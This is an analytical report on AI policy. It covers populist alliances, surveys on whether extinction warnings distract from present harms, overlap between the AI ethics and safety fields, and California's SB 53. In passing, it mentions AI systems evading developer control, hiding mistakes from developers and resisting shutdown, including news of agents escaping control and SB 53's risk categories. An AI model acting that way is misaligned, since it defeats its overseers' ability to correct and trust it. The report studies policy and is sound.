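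Sanders and Bannon agreed that technology "oligarchs" had too much power. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reports that they disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and the rest of the American AI industry before turning to rules at home. They also differed on method. Stan (2026), in *Hit the brakes*, quotes Bannon calling for executive action because Congress would take too long.

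This disagreement is serious for safety advocates because a pause without China could move the danger elsewhere. A treaty and chip controls are compatible in principle, and Sanders's bills include export restrictions. But he would use them to spread safety rules, while Bannon wants to keep a rival out. China has less reason to sign a treaty if the restrictions will continue whatever it does.

### The case for a mass movement

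Transformer accepts most of these objections but still thinks that joining the populists "may be the only way" for concerns about extinction to be heard. It considers it optimistic, or even naive, to hope for strong rules designed by experts instead in the current political climate. Leicht proposes to start with transparency and whistleblower protection, build up independent auditing, and add stricter rules where audits find problems. This plan avoids a premature ban, but it may be too slow for someone who expects superintelligence within a few years.

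Coxon's resignation suggests that public anger can help a warning spread. His post drew more than 100 million views within days, while a similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that most Americans had turned against data centres early in 2026, so Coxon's audience was already worried about AI. He adds that people may have shared the post partly because others did, and that its reach is not evidence that Coxon was right.

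Leicht had doubted that a cause backed by the far left and far right would win over moderates. He was partly wrong. Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, governors from opposite parties who had welcomed the industry, both moved to pause or restrict data centres that summer. But Leicht had also predicted that moderates would adopt the popular complaints and leave out extinction, and limits on data centres fit that prediction. The progressive candidate Abdul El-Sayed went further, proposing a federal AI regulator in July. By September, Common Dreams reported, he thought this insufficient and backed a pause.

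Instead of a mass movement, Leicht proposes narrow organisations that each speak for people with a particular concern, such as artists campaigning on copyright. This would largely solve the problem of candour, because the artists really do care most about copyright, but it would leave few people asking for a treaty on superintelligence. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends meeting people in unions, churches and town halls and building a coalition of people who oppose concentrated power, possibly for different reasons.

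A reader who commented on the Transformer article thinks safety advocates need to build trust. People believe Sanders when he talks about extinction, the reader argues, because he also takes up environmental concerns that many safety advocates consider unimportant. The reader therefore wants safety advocates to make trades with the populist left. For example, they might support union jobs and lower electricity bills, and in return ask unions and environmental groups to insist on inspections inside laboratories. The agreement would be tested most when Congress offered one partner what it wanted and left out the rest.

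Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, wants Congress to protect children online, but she told Axios before the September assembly that parents "don't trade lives" and would not accept a good children's law in exchange for a bad AI law. Refusing such a deal would help safety advocates if the AI law did too little to prevent catastrophe. But Garcia also campaigns against AI's harms to children, so she has her own reasons to reject a bad AI law and might not insist on a clause that concerned only superintelligence.

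## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

If talk of extinction distracts from present harms, people who hear it should care less about the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain and found little sign of it. But critics also say that talk of extinction diverts grants, careers and lawmakers' time, which a survey of opinion can't settle.

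### Three experiments with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short lead texts that presented AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

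In February, participants rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each kind of harm. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question mixed up likelihood and seriousness, so in May they asked separately how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of the extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
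|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
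| Impact of present harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted P-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least this large, corrected for the many outcomes the researchers tested. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

The extinction headlines made readers think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not make readers think it was less capable of causing present harm, and in February that rating rose slightly. In the June experiment, people in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, and thought the two would be about equally serious if they happened.

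Only the May figure for impact fits the distraction charge. People who had read about extinction thought the impact of present harms would be 0.42 points smaller on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. A contrast effect could explain it, since a biased hiring program may look less serious to someone who has just read about human extinction.

The June experiment did not reproduce the fall. It was larger, and each participant rated every harm on the list, whereas in May each had rated one harm of each kind. Its uncorrected P-value of 0.45 implies that the true effect probably lies between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. This is consistent with a small distraction but not with one as large as in May.

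The article's title is therefore a little stronger than its data justify. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes gives a fair summary in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

The design also has limits that more participants would not remove. The first two experiments included rankings, but the test of distraction relied on separate ratings. A participant could give both dangers nine out of ten, whereas a foundation with one grant has to choose between them. The experiments measured the effect of five headlines, while the critics object to years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat chatbots as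 human, interprets the result the same way, as evidence against a simple version of distraction in individual minds that leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

### Worrying about both

A much smaller experiment, which a participant in an AI safety course posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, had similar results. The survey asked 82 students about AI safety and AI bias, and varied which subject came first. Students who were asked about AI safety first considered bias no less significant than the others did, and were no less willing to support research funding to address it. They supported policy against AI bias slightly more (β = 0.23). Students who worried more about one subject also tended to worry more about the other, though the correlation was weak (r = 0.28).

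The extra support for policy against bias may be due to chance. The author made six comparisons, three in each direction, and only this one was significant. If the comparisons were independent, there was about a one in four chance of at least one false positive. The author also wanted to show that the two causes are allies. The survey is more useful as a weak check on the Zurich result than as evidence that fear of extinction increases concern about bias.

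In September 2026 the American public heard far more such warnings than any experiment could present. After weeks of news about AI agents escaping their developers' control, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 53 per cent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. That figure had barely changed since March, though it should have fallen if fear of extinction displaced everyday worries.

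This is only suggestive, because the warnings may have lowered everyday worry while something else, such as news about jobs, raised it again. The question about daily life also doesn't mention discrimination or surveillance. But another question forced a choice, and even after the September warnings, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so. Harm by people includes much of what the ethics camp studies, but also a terrorist using a chatbot to design a virus.

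### Which message moves people

Campaigners who fear extinction study public opinion to learn whether to begin with extinction or with present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested this for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. The foundation wants the public to demand regulation, and hopes that rules adopted because of present harms will later help to prevent catastrophe. It therefore had an interest in finding an effective message, but no obvious reason to want messages about its own greatest fear to work badly.

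On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and participants picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each participant answered 15 questions and saw every message about three times. This method forces people to choose between messages, unlike the ratings in the Zurich experiments.

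On average, messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, contrary to the claim in the paper's summary that it did worst "across all demographics".

This doesn't mean that the public prefers the ethics camp's agenda. Inequality, the theme closest to that agenda, also did poorly, and no theme dealt specifically with biased algorithms. Mental health did badly largely because of a single message, in which someone says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Each theme had only three messages, so one awkward sentence can change the ranking.

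Jobs was the winning theme, but people who choose that message in a survey may still not write to a senator. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely linked the danger with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. About 60 per cent worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. Seismic found that the public ranks extinction lowest among its concerns about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. But a low-ranked concern can still be widespread. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

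The Future of Life Institute's voter poll shows the same difference between agreeing with a demand and acting on it. The institute surveyed 1,004 likely US voters on 19 and 20 February 2026 to test support for the principles of its own Pro-Human AI Declaration. *New Poll* (2026) reports that 69 per cent agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe, and 9 per cent disagreed. Support for measures against present harms was only slightly higher. For example, 74 per cent wanted safety tests for chatbots before release, and 73 per cent wanted developers to be liable for defects. The margin of error was 4.7 points, so these differences may be due to chance.

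So a ban on superintelligence is about as popular as the measures on present harms, yet extinction came last in Seismic's test. The two results are compatible, because people give up nothing by agreeing with a statement. The institute's headline question also made agreement easy. Voters could choose a vision in which humans stay in charge, children and privacy are protected, power is not concentrated and companies answer for harm, or one of fast progress with few rules, in which markets decide what works. They preferred the first by 80 per cent to 10, but that result doesn't show which parts of it they wanted or what they would give up to get it.

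Warnings about extinction can change minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that after a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard, audience members' median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Those who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. But this audience's initial estimate was unusually high, and an evening's discussion is much more persuasive than a slogan.

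Opinion has also moved since Seismic did its research. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. Respondents in Seismic's survey had ranked AI below climate change among important problems. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that by October 2026, Americans surveyed by Chapman University were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change. The Seismic and Chapman surveys asked different questions, so they don't measure a trend, but voters no longer overlook AI, though what they fear most is still what affects them directly.

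If safety groups follow Seismic's advice, extinction will lose attention, rather than present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues recognize this danger, and warn that a campaign about chatbots and children could stop at parental controls and never lead to the testing and auditing that might also prevent a catastrophe.

### Grants

Near the end of 2023, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum looked beyond opinion surveys for signs that talk of extinction was drawing attention from present harms. The contributor, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety camp than to the ethics camp, called each piece of evidence weak on its own. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, but they cover the months when the dispute became public.

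Google searches for ethics advocates and organisations stayed about as common after the warnings of spring 2023, or became more common. In the contributor's statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The contributor assumed that no hidden factor drove both kinds of search, but admitted this was probably untrue.

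Later search data also give little support to the idea that talk of extinction drew attention away from other subjects. Trippenbach and colleagues followed Google searches up to September 2025 and found that interest in "AI extinction" stayed very low, apart from a peak when the extinction statement came out. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, after news of a teenager's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them.

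The forum contributor's figures on grants are more direct evidence on the charge. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000, and in August 2023 a three-year grant of $1.33 million, which raised the yearly amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. The foundation's support for Timnit Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

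More money has followed, including $73.5 million that the McGovern Foundation committed to "AI for humanity" across 144 organisations, an average of about half a million dollars each. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which reports these figures, criticises such programmes for funding awareness of the problem rather than independent checks on AI systems. Total funding can therefore grow while the checks that many ethics researchers want remain scarce.

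These sums do not refute the charge, because ethics groups might have received even more if nobody had warned about extinction. The $336 million that AlgorithmWatch says one foundation directed to AI safety research does not prove the charge either. To show diversion, a critic needs to identify a funder who would otherwise have paid for work on present harms. The two sides have different best-known donors. Ford and MacArthur support ethics groups, while Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn are among the safety movement's most influential donors. There is little sign that Moskovitz or Tallinn would have paid for audits of welfare algorithms if they had feared extinction less.

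Another difficulty is separating the effects of extinction warnings from those of ChatGPT. Swoboda and colleagues make this point against the claim that the warnings brought AI companies more investment, since ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the warnings. The same objection applies to the forum contributor's reassuring figures. ChatGPT made AI famous, which would have raised interest in the ethics camp even if talk of extinction was drawing some of it away.

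Diversion is more plausible where many researchers compete for the same money. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which draws on the views of experts, argues that researchers learn from a call for proposals on technical topics which methods the funder values, and so are discouraged from proposing studies of people. Its examples are OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute. The British case matters more for the charge of diversion, because the government could have spent that public money on something other than alignment. The paper describes how a call can put applicants off, but doesn't count the proposals lost.

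Public funders also neglected ethics before the quarrel began. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* cites a 2023 analysis of two decades of European Union research funding, which found that fewer than a third of AI-related funding calls mentioned trustworthiness, privacy or ethics. Almost all the AI-related calls came before the extinction letters, so funders who wanted useful technology overlooked present harms without talk of extinction to distract them.

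### Careers and lawmakers' time

The allegation about careers dates from the summer of 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, which argues for taking small risks of catastrophe seriously, quotes a *Washington Post* article on how elite universities such as Stanford had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse". Critics in the article said that people who warn of extinction obsess over one kind of catastrophe and ignore many others.

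Money did shape careers. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that safety donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade, creating a pipeline into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Recruitment has since spread to the media. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley took on experienced video makers, including former climate activists and a creator who used to discuss romance novels, and required that 60 per cent of their output concern AI's effects on society. The climate activists who switched to AI took their attention from climate change rather than from AI's present harms, and the fellowship also allowed videos about automation at work.

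To show that the ethics camp lost people, someone would have to follow students choosing between AI ethics and AI safety. The pipeline shows where people went, but not where they would have gone without it.

The evidence on lawmakers is better, since they leave written records. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read the reports of all 18 US state AI committees that had published one, and compared the risks they discussed with those in the research literature. Discrimination or toxic content came up in 61 per cent of the committee reports. None discussed AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, although 48 per cent of the research papers did.

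| Risk | Research papers | State committee reports |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 70% | 61% |
| Systems that work less well for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | none |

These committees did not mention extinction, as they would have if it had taken over their agendas. The promise of benefits took up more of their attention. They discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks in one sector after another, and in agriculture they mentioned no risks. They also heard a great deal from industry. Of the 35 outside contributors to New Jersey's report, 19 came from companies and three from civic groups. All these reports predate Senator Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, so they can't show what state legislators have done since the warnings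 of September 2026.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) found a similar pattern in Congress, based on 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. Leach identified three beliefs that industry witnesses promoted and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead. According to Leach, the promised benefits did the most to push present harms aside. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that future tools might help with cancer and climate change but admitted that current ones could not. Senators later repeated such hopes with fewer qualifications.

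Leach set out to find ideas that serve the industry, so finding some was to be expected. But the analysis counts against the distraction charge, because Leach agrees with the critics about the technology and quotes Bender throughout, yet did not mainly blame talk of extinction. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away but still said that a pause was not going to happen. Two of the six hearings dealt with journalism and election deepfakes.

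The strongest contrary example is the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Three of its four discussions of risk concerned subjects close to existential risk, while one covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The forum contributor counted this as some evidence of crowding out. The organisers replied that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with bias and misinformation. That was a reason for a narrow agenda, but ministers still spent most of their time over the two days on catastrophe. The House of Lords did not share that emphasis. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers.

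Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which promotes fairness and accountability, describes a different way the extinction debate could harm civil rights work. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money going to opposing AI camps has polarised the field, so that policymakers either embrace "AI safety" or, like the Trump administration, resist it. A politician who rejects the whole subject as doom-mongering may also reject rules against discrimination. Surveys about headlines would not detect this, because voters could care about bias as much as ever while a law against it lost votes in the legislature.

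## Do the two research fields share problems and people?

If work on present harms and work on future catastrophe support each other, researchers in the two fields should often study the same problems, read each other's papers and sometimes write together. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that they do study many of the same problems, but mostly separately.

### Problems in common

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers, collected up to July 2025. They listed 60 risks and 79 remedies discussed in ethics, and 56 risks and 70 remedies discussed in safety. One of them then read every paper's title and abstract and gave the paper up to three labels, first from its own field's list and then from both lists combined. They counted it as overlap when a paper fitted a label from the other field's list.

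The fields overlapped on several broad problems, though they tended to ask different questions about them.

| Shared problem | Typical question in ethics papers | Typical question in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque systems | Can people affected by a decision get an explanation they can act on? | What happens inside the model, and can engineers monitor and control it? |
| Unreliable tests and results | Do the tests show whether outcomes are fair? | Do the tests reveal weaknesses, misuse and dangerous abilities? |
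| Weak governance | Who is accountable and liable? | Does the system stay reliable throughout its life? |
| Undisclosed training data | Does the data include abusive or copyrighted material? | What does the model memorise, and how does the data affect its abilities? |

The two fields also share remedies. Both try to find out what people value and build it into AI systems, and both work on audits and ways to prevent misuse. But only ethics papers discussed involving affected people in design, and nearly all the papers on tracing which parts of a model produce a given behaviour were safety papers.

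The two fields can use the same word for separate problems. "Transparency" covers both explaining a decision to a rejected loan applicant and revealing a model's hidden goals, but a clear letter to the applicant does nothing to reveal those goals. The overlap is more convincing where the fields use the same tool. For example, ethics researchers use autoencoders, networks that learn a compressed version of their data, to find bias in what a model has learned, and safety researchers use them to identify the concepts it works with. A remedy for one problem can also worsen another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups.

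Much of the safety research in the collection has little to do with catastrophe. The label "suboptimal modeling choices" applied 282 times, while self-improving AI came up 37 times and AI that resists being shut down 34 times. Some of the overlap is therefore between ethics researchers and engineers who want software to work properly, which is weak evidence of any overlap with people who fear extinction.

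### Four ways of treating the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also examined how papers deal with the other field, using two scales from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions, and integration measures how far it combines both fields' concerns. An AI model, GPT-6 Luna, scored the full text of all but 19 papers, which were not available online in full. Counting a 3 or 4 as high gives four modes, one for each combination of high and low scores.

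| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote an ethics paper, which they don't name, that calls fears of losing control "an extremely premature set of concerns", because a machine has to work before it can work too well. A safety paper dismisses attempts to build machines with full moral judgment and argues only for machines that are "inherently stable and safe".

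In a typical case of disengagement, a paper tests whether a ranking is fair by checking whether a fair sampling method could have produced it, which doesn't require mentioning AI safety.

In compartmentalized coexistence, the concerns of both fields appear side by side but do not affect each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count the experiment in which Americans voted on rules for a chatbot as an example. It used a safety technique to give the public a say, but hardly addressed what safety researchers worry about most.

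Critical bridging papers discuss the disagreement openly and look for work the two fields can do together. Examples include Prunkl and Whittlestone's analysis of "near-term" and "long-term", and Stix and Maas's proposal for incompletely theorized agreements.

The figure for disengagement looks worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the dispute, but their method counts any paper that scores low on both scales. That could include a paper by a statistician who was only trying to improve a measure of fairness. They also don't compare these two fields with other neighbouring fields, where most papers may ignore each other too. The count of references is better evidence of separation, because 75 per cent of ethics papers and 60 per cent of safety papers never refer to the other field, even in passing.

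Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, which fits Häggström's impression that calls for silence came mostly from the ethics side. Safety papers were about twice as likely as ethics papers to fall under coexistence or bridging. But only 32 papers were confrontational, 26 of them from ethics. The collection also leaves out social media and the online forums where safety researchers do much of their arguing.

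The fields meet mainly over values. About 31 per cent of both bridging and confrontational papers dealt with moral reasoning as a remedy, compared with 10 per cent of disengaged papers. Bridging papers might apply a training method from safety research to the question of whose values a model should follow, while confrontational papers express doubt that conflicting values can be combined into one target. No paper in either group dealt with making models robust against attack, a subject that a fifth of the disengaged papers addressed.

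Coexistence is the mode most like an alliance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see its appeal, because it lets groups build a broad coalition and face regulators together without settling their differences. But they warn that it also makes superficial co-optation easier.

They found that papers in the three rarer modes named discrimination and related harms as a risk more often than disengaged papers did (42 to 50 per cent, against 35), but offered methods for making AI fairer less often (18 to 25 per cent, against 30). The individual differences may be due to chance. Co-optation may account for some of this, but it is unlikely to be the main explanation, because confrontational papers, which come mostly from the ethics field, showed the same pattern. The pattern could also arise because papers about governance mention discrimination without developing new ways to measure it.

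All these figures depend on uncertain judgments. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves to check the AI model. Their agreement with the model was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the check was not fully independent. They also left out self-described "sociotechnical AI safety" work, which likely includes many attempts to bridge the two fields.

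### Who writes with whom

To study the researchers, Roytburg and Miller took 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. By their keywords, 46 per cent of these papers were purely about ethics, 45 per cent purely about safety, and 9.5 per cent mixed.

In their network, each dot is a researcher with at least two of the papers, and a line joins any two who have written together. Overall, 83.1 per cent of the lines joined people from the same field, a measure called homophily. Among collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent were with other safety researchers, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2 per cent.

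The overall figure is higher than the figure for either field because a line between the fields lowers both fields' figures but is counted only once in the overall one. For every 100 such lines, the percentages imply about 277 within safety and 215 within ethics, so about 492 of 592 lines stay inside a field. If two groups of similar size chose co-authors without regard to field, only about half of the lines would stay inside a field.

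This is a strong preference, but the map makes the two groups look more distinct than they are. Of the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers, 51 per cent had a mixed record. The three percentages are consistent only if there are two groups, so Roytburg and Miller must have either left the mixed researchers out of this calculation or assigned each of them to one group. Leaving them out would remove the people most likely to connect the fields. But a mixed record may mean little. "Transparency" is on the ethics list of keywords and "AI transparency" is on the safety list, so a single phrase could be enough to give a researcher a mixed record.

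Roytburg and Miller then looked for the researchers who connect the two fields. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. The best-connected 1 per cent of researchers, about 46 people, were on 58 per cent of these chains, and the top 5 per cent were on 88 per cent. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected researchers, homophily rose from 83.1 to 89.7 per cent. They conclude that the link between the fields is fragile.

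Their control test weakens that conclusion. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same researchers, which removes any real division, the top 1 per cent were still on 52.9 per cent of the routes. A few prolific authors connect the whole network, and the link between safety and ethics depends on them only slightly more than a link between randomly assigned groups would.

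The distances between researchers show a similar problem. Of the pairs with one researcher from each field, 16.9 per cent were connected within five steps, fewer than the 21.5 per cent expected if field labels were assigned at random. But the figure was only 15 per cent for pairs of ethics researchers, compared with 23.6 per cent for pairs of safety researchers. An ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher, so part of the distance between the fields exists because ethics researchers are far from one another.

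The network also misses people who cooperate outside these conferences. Roytburg and Miller excluded the preprints that safety researchers rely on, and co-authorship can't show who learns from whom. But the fields rarely cite each other, which suggests that there isn't much hidden exchange.

### Why researchers stay in their own field

*Studying People to Study AI*, published in August 2026, combines a survey of 93 experts with 17 interviews. It is mainly about why so few AI researchers run interviews, experiments and other studies with people, but the experts also described what keeps the two fields apart. Most of the experts were recruited through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which brings both fields together.

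The survey sorted people by whether their work was technical, sociotechnical, governance or philosophical. Although 77 of the 93 identified with more than one type, technical researchers collaborated across types significantly less than governance or sociotechnical researchers did. The categories don't match the two camps exactly, since a technical researcher may work on fairness.

These experts did not seem divided over which harms matter. Asked about four risks, they rated biased decisions and human extinction as more serious than the loss of programming skills or the decline of less common languages, and these ratings did not differ significantly between types of researcher. One interviewee said of the two communities that "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same", and that the difficulty was meeting the right people.

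That agreement is encouraging for the both-and message, but the survey sampled people who were likely to agree. People who consider extinction a fantasy, as Maréchal does, have little reason to attend a conference on safe and ethical AI. With only 25 to 32 people in each of the three main groups, the survey could also have missed moderate differences between them.

The experts disagreed more about evidence. Technical researchers saw less value in studying people than sociotechnical researchers did, and some distrusted interviews because they considered them easy to manipulate. A sociotechnical researcher complained that an "obsession with scaling" made it hard to explain what researchers can learn from careful work with ten people.

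Money and career pressures also help keep the fields apart. One interviewee said a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had abandoned a $300,000 study of people using AI. A doctoral student whose supervisor wanted to improve benchmark scores planned to slip social questions into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. Such a student might gladly work with ethics researchers, but a network of co-authors would show no collaboration between them.

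The two fields can share a venue on unequal terms. An interviewee in governance said that at the association's conference "the safety groups have money and presence", and another said the attempt to bridge the fields "didn't quite work this year". *Studying People to Study AI* warns of "human-washing", in which researchers add human participants to make a study look valid without doing the work properly. This would co-opt a method, whereas the critics usually complain about the co-optation of a cause.

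Together, the studies support the both-and message as a claim about what is possible, but they are evidence against it as a description of how researchers work. The two fields can share methods even if their researchers don't write papers together. An auditor looking for bias can use a safety researcher's method for inspecting models without meeting its inventor, as long as the auditor knows the method exists. Roytburg and Miller recommend using safety methods this way, and holding conference sessions that require technical and social scientists to write together. They also propose tests that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats groups fairly.

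Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that public oversight, including independent audits and accident reporting, was a theme in 13 of the 38 safety papers that tried to bridge the fields, but in only one of the 21 ethics papers that did. It was also a theme in seven of the 26 ethics papers that attacked the safety field. These numbers are small, but papers on this theme broadly agreed with one another, which suggests that hostile ethics critics and conciliatory safety researchers could support some of the same audits.

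## Shared demands for transparency, whistleblower protection and researcher access

An auditor can't properly check an AI system if its developer keeps the training data and failed tests secret. Campaigners from both camps have therefore demanded that developers publish how they test and control their systems, that employees be free to report what those publications leave out, and that outside researchers be free to test the products themselves.

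Transparency, whistleblower protection and researcher access are useful to both AI safety advocates and ethics critics, because nobody knows in advance what the information will show. An engineer reading a company's internal test results might learn that a model gives worse medical advice to women, or that it hides its mistakes from its developers. California and New York both enacted part of this agenda in 2025, but their laws deal almost entirely with catastrophes.

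### What developers have to publish

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that reports how well a model works for different groups of people. A card for a facial recognition system could show that the system misidentifies dark-skinned women more often than light-skinned men. Safety researchers want developers to publish other results as well, such as whether a model could escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon.

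California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report on weapons and loss of control, but not on error rates for different groups. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025), its sponsors were the Secure AI Project, the youth movement Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, an economic justice group.

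The law itself, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to take one of three forms:

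- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

| What SB 53 requires | From whom | Contents | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
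| Safety framework | Large developers | How the company manages catastrophic risk, under ten headings | Yes |
| Report on each new model: product facts | All frontier developers | Website, contact method, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions | Yes |
| Report on each new model: risks | Large developers | Assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, other steps under the framework | Yes |
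| Assessments of internal use | Large developers | Catastrophic risk from models the company uses itself | No, summaries go to a state office |
| Incident reports | All frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | No, apart from yearly anonymous totals from 2027 |

Only the seven product facts are unrelated to catastrophes or similar accidents. The incident reports extend slightly below the threshold of 50 people, since a loss of control that injures one person counts. But a developer could release a chatbot that gives worse medical advice to women and still comply fully with SB 53. The law lets developers publish the required information in a model card, which Mitchell and Gebru's team designed to reveal such differences.

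A developer writes its own framework and chooses its own danger thresholds, so it can set them high. It then has to comply with the published framework or pay a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has to publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days, which makes it harder to weaken a safety policy quietly.

The safety camp wanted more than SB 53 offered. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter called it a "weaker sequel" to the vetoed SB 1047 (*AISN #63*, 2025). Late amendments weakened the bill further. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential, according to another analysis by the California Legislature.

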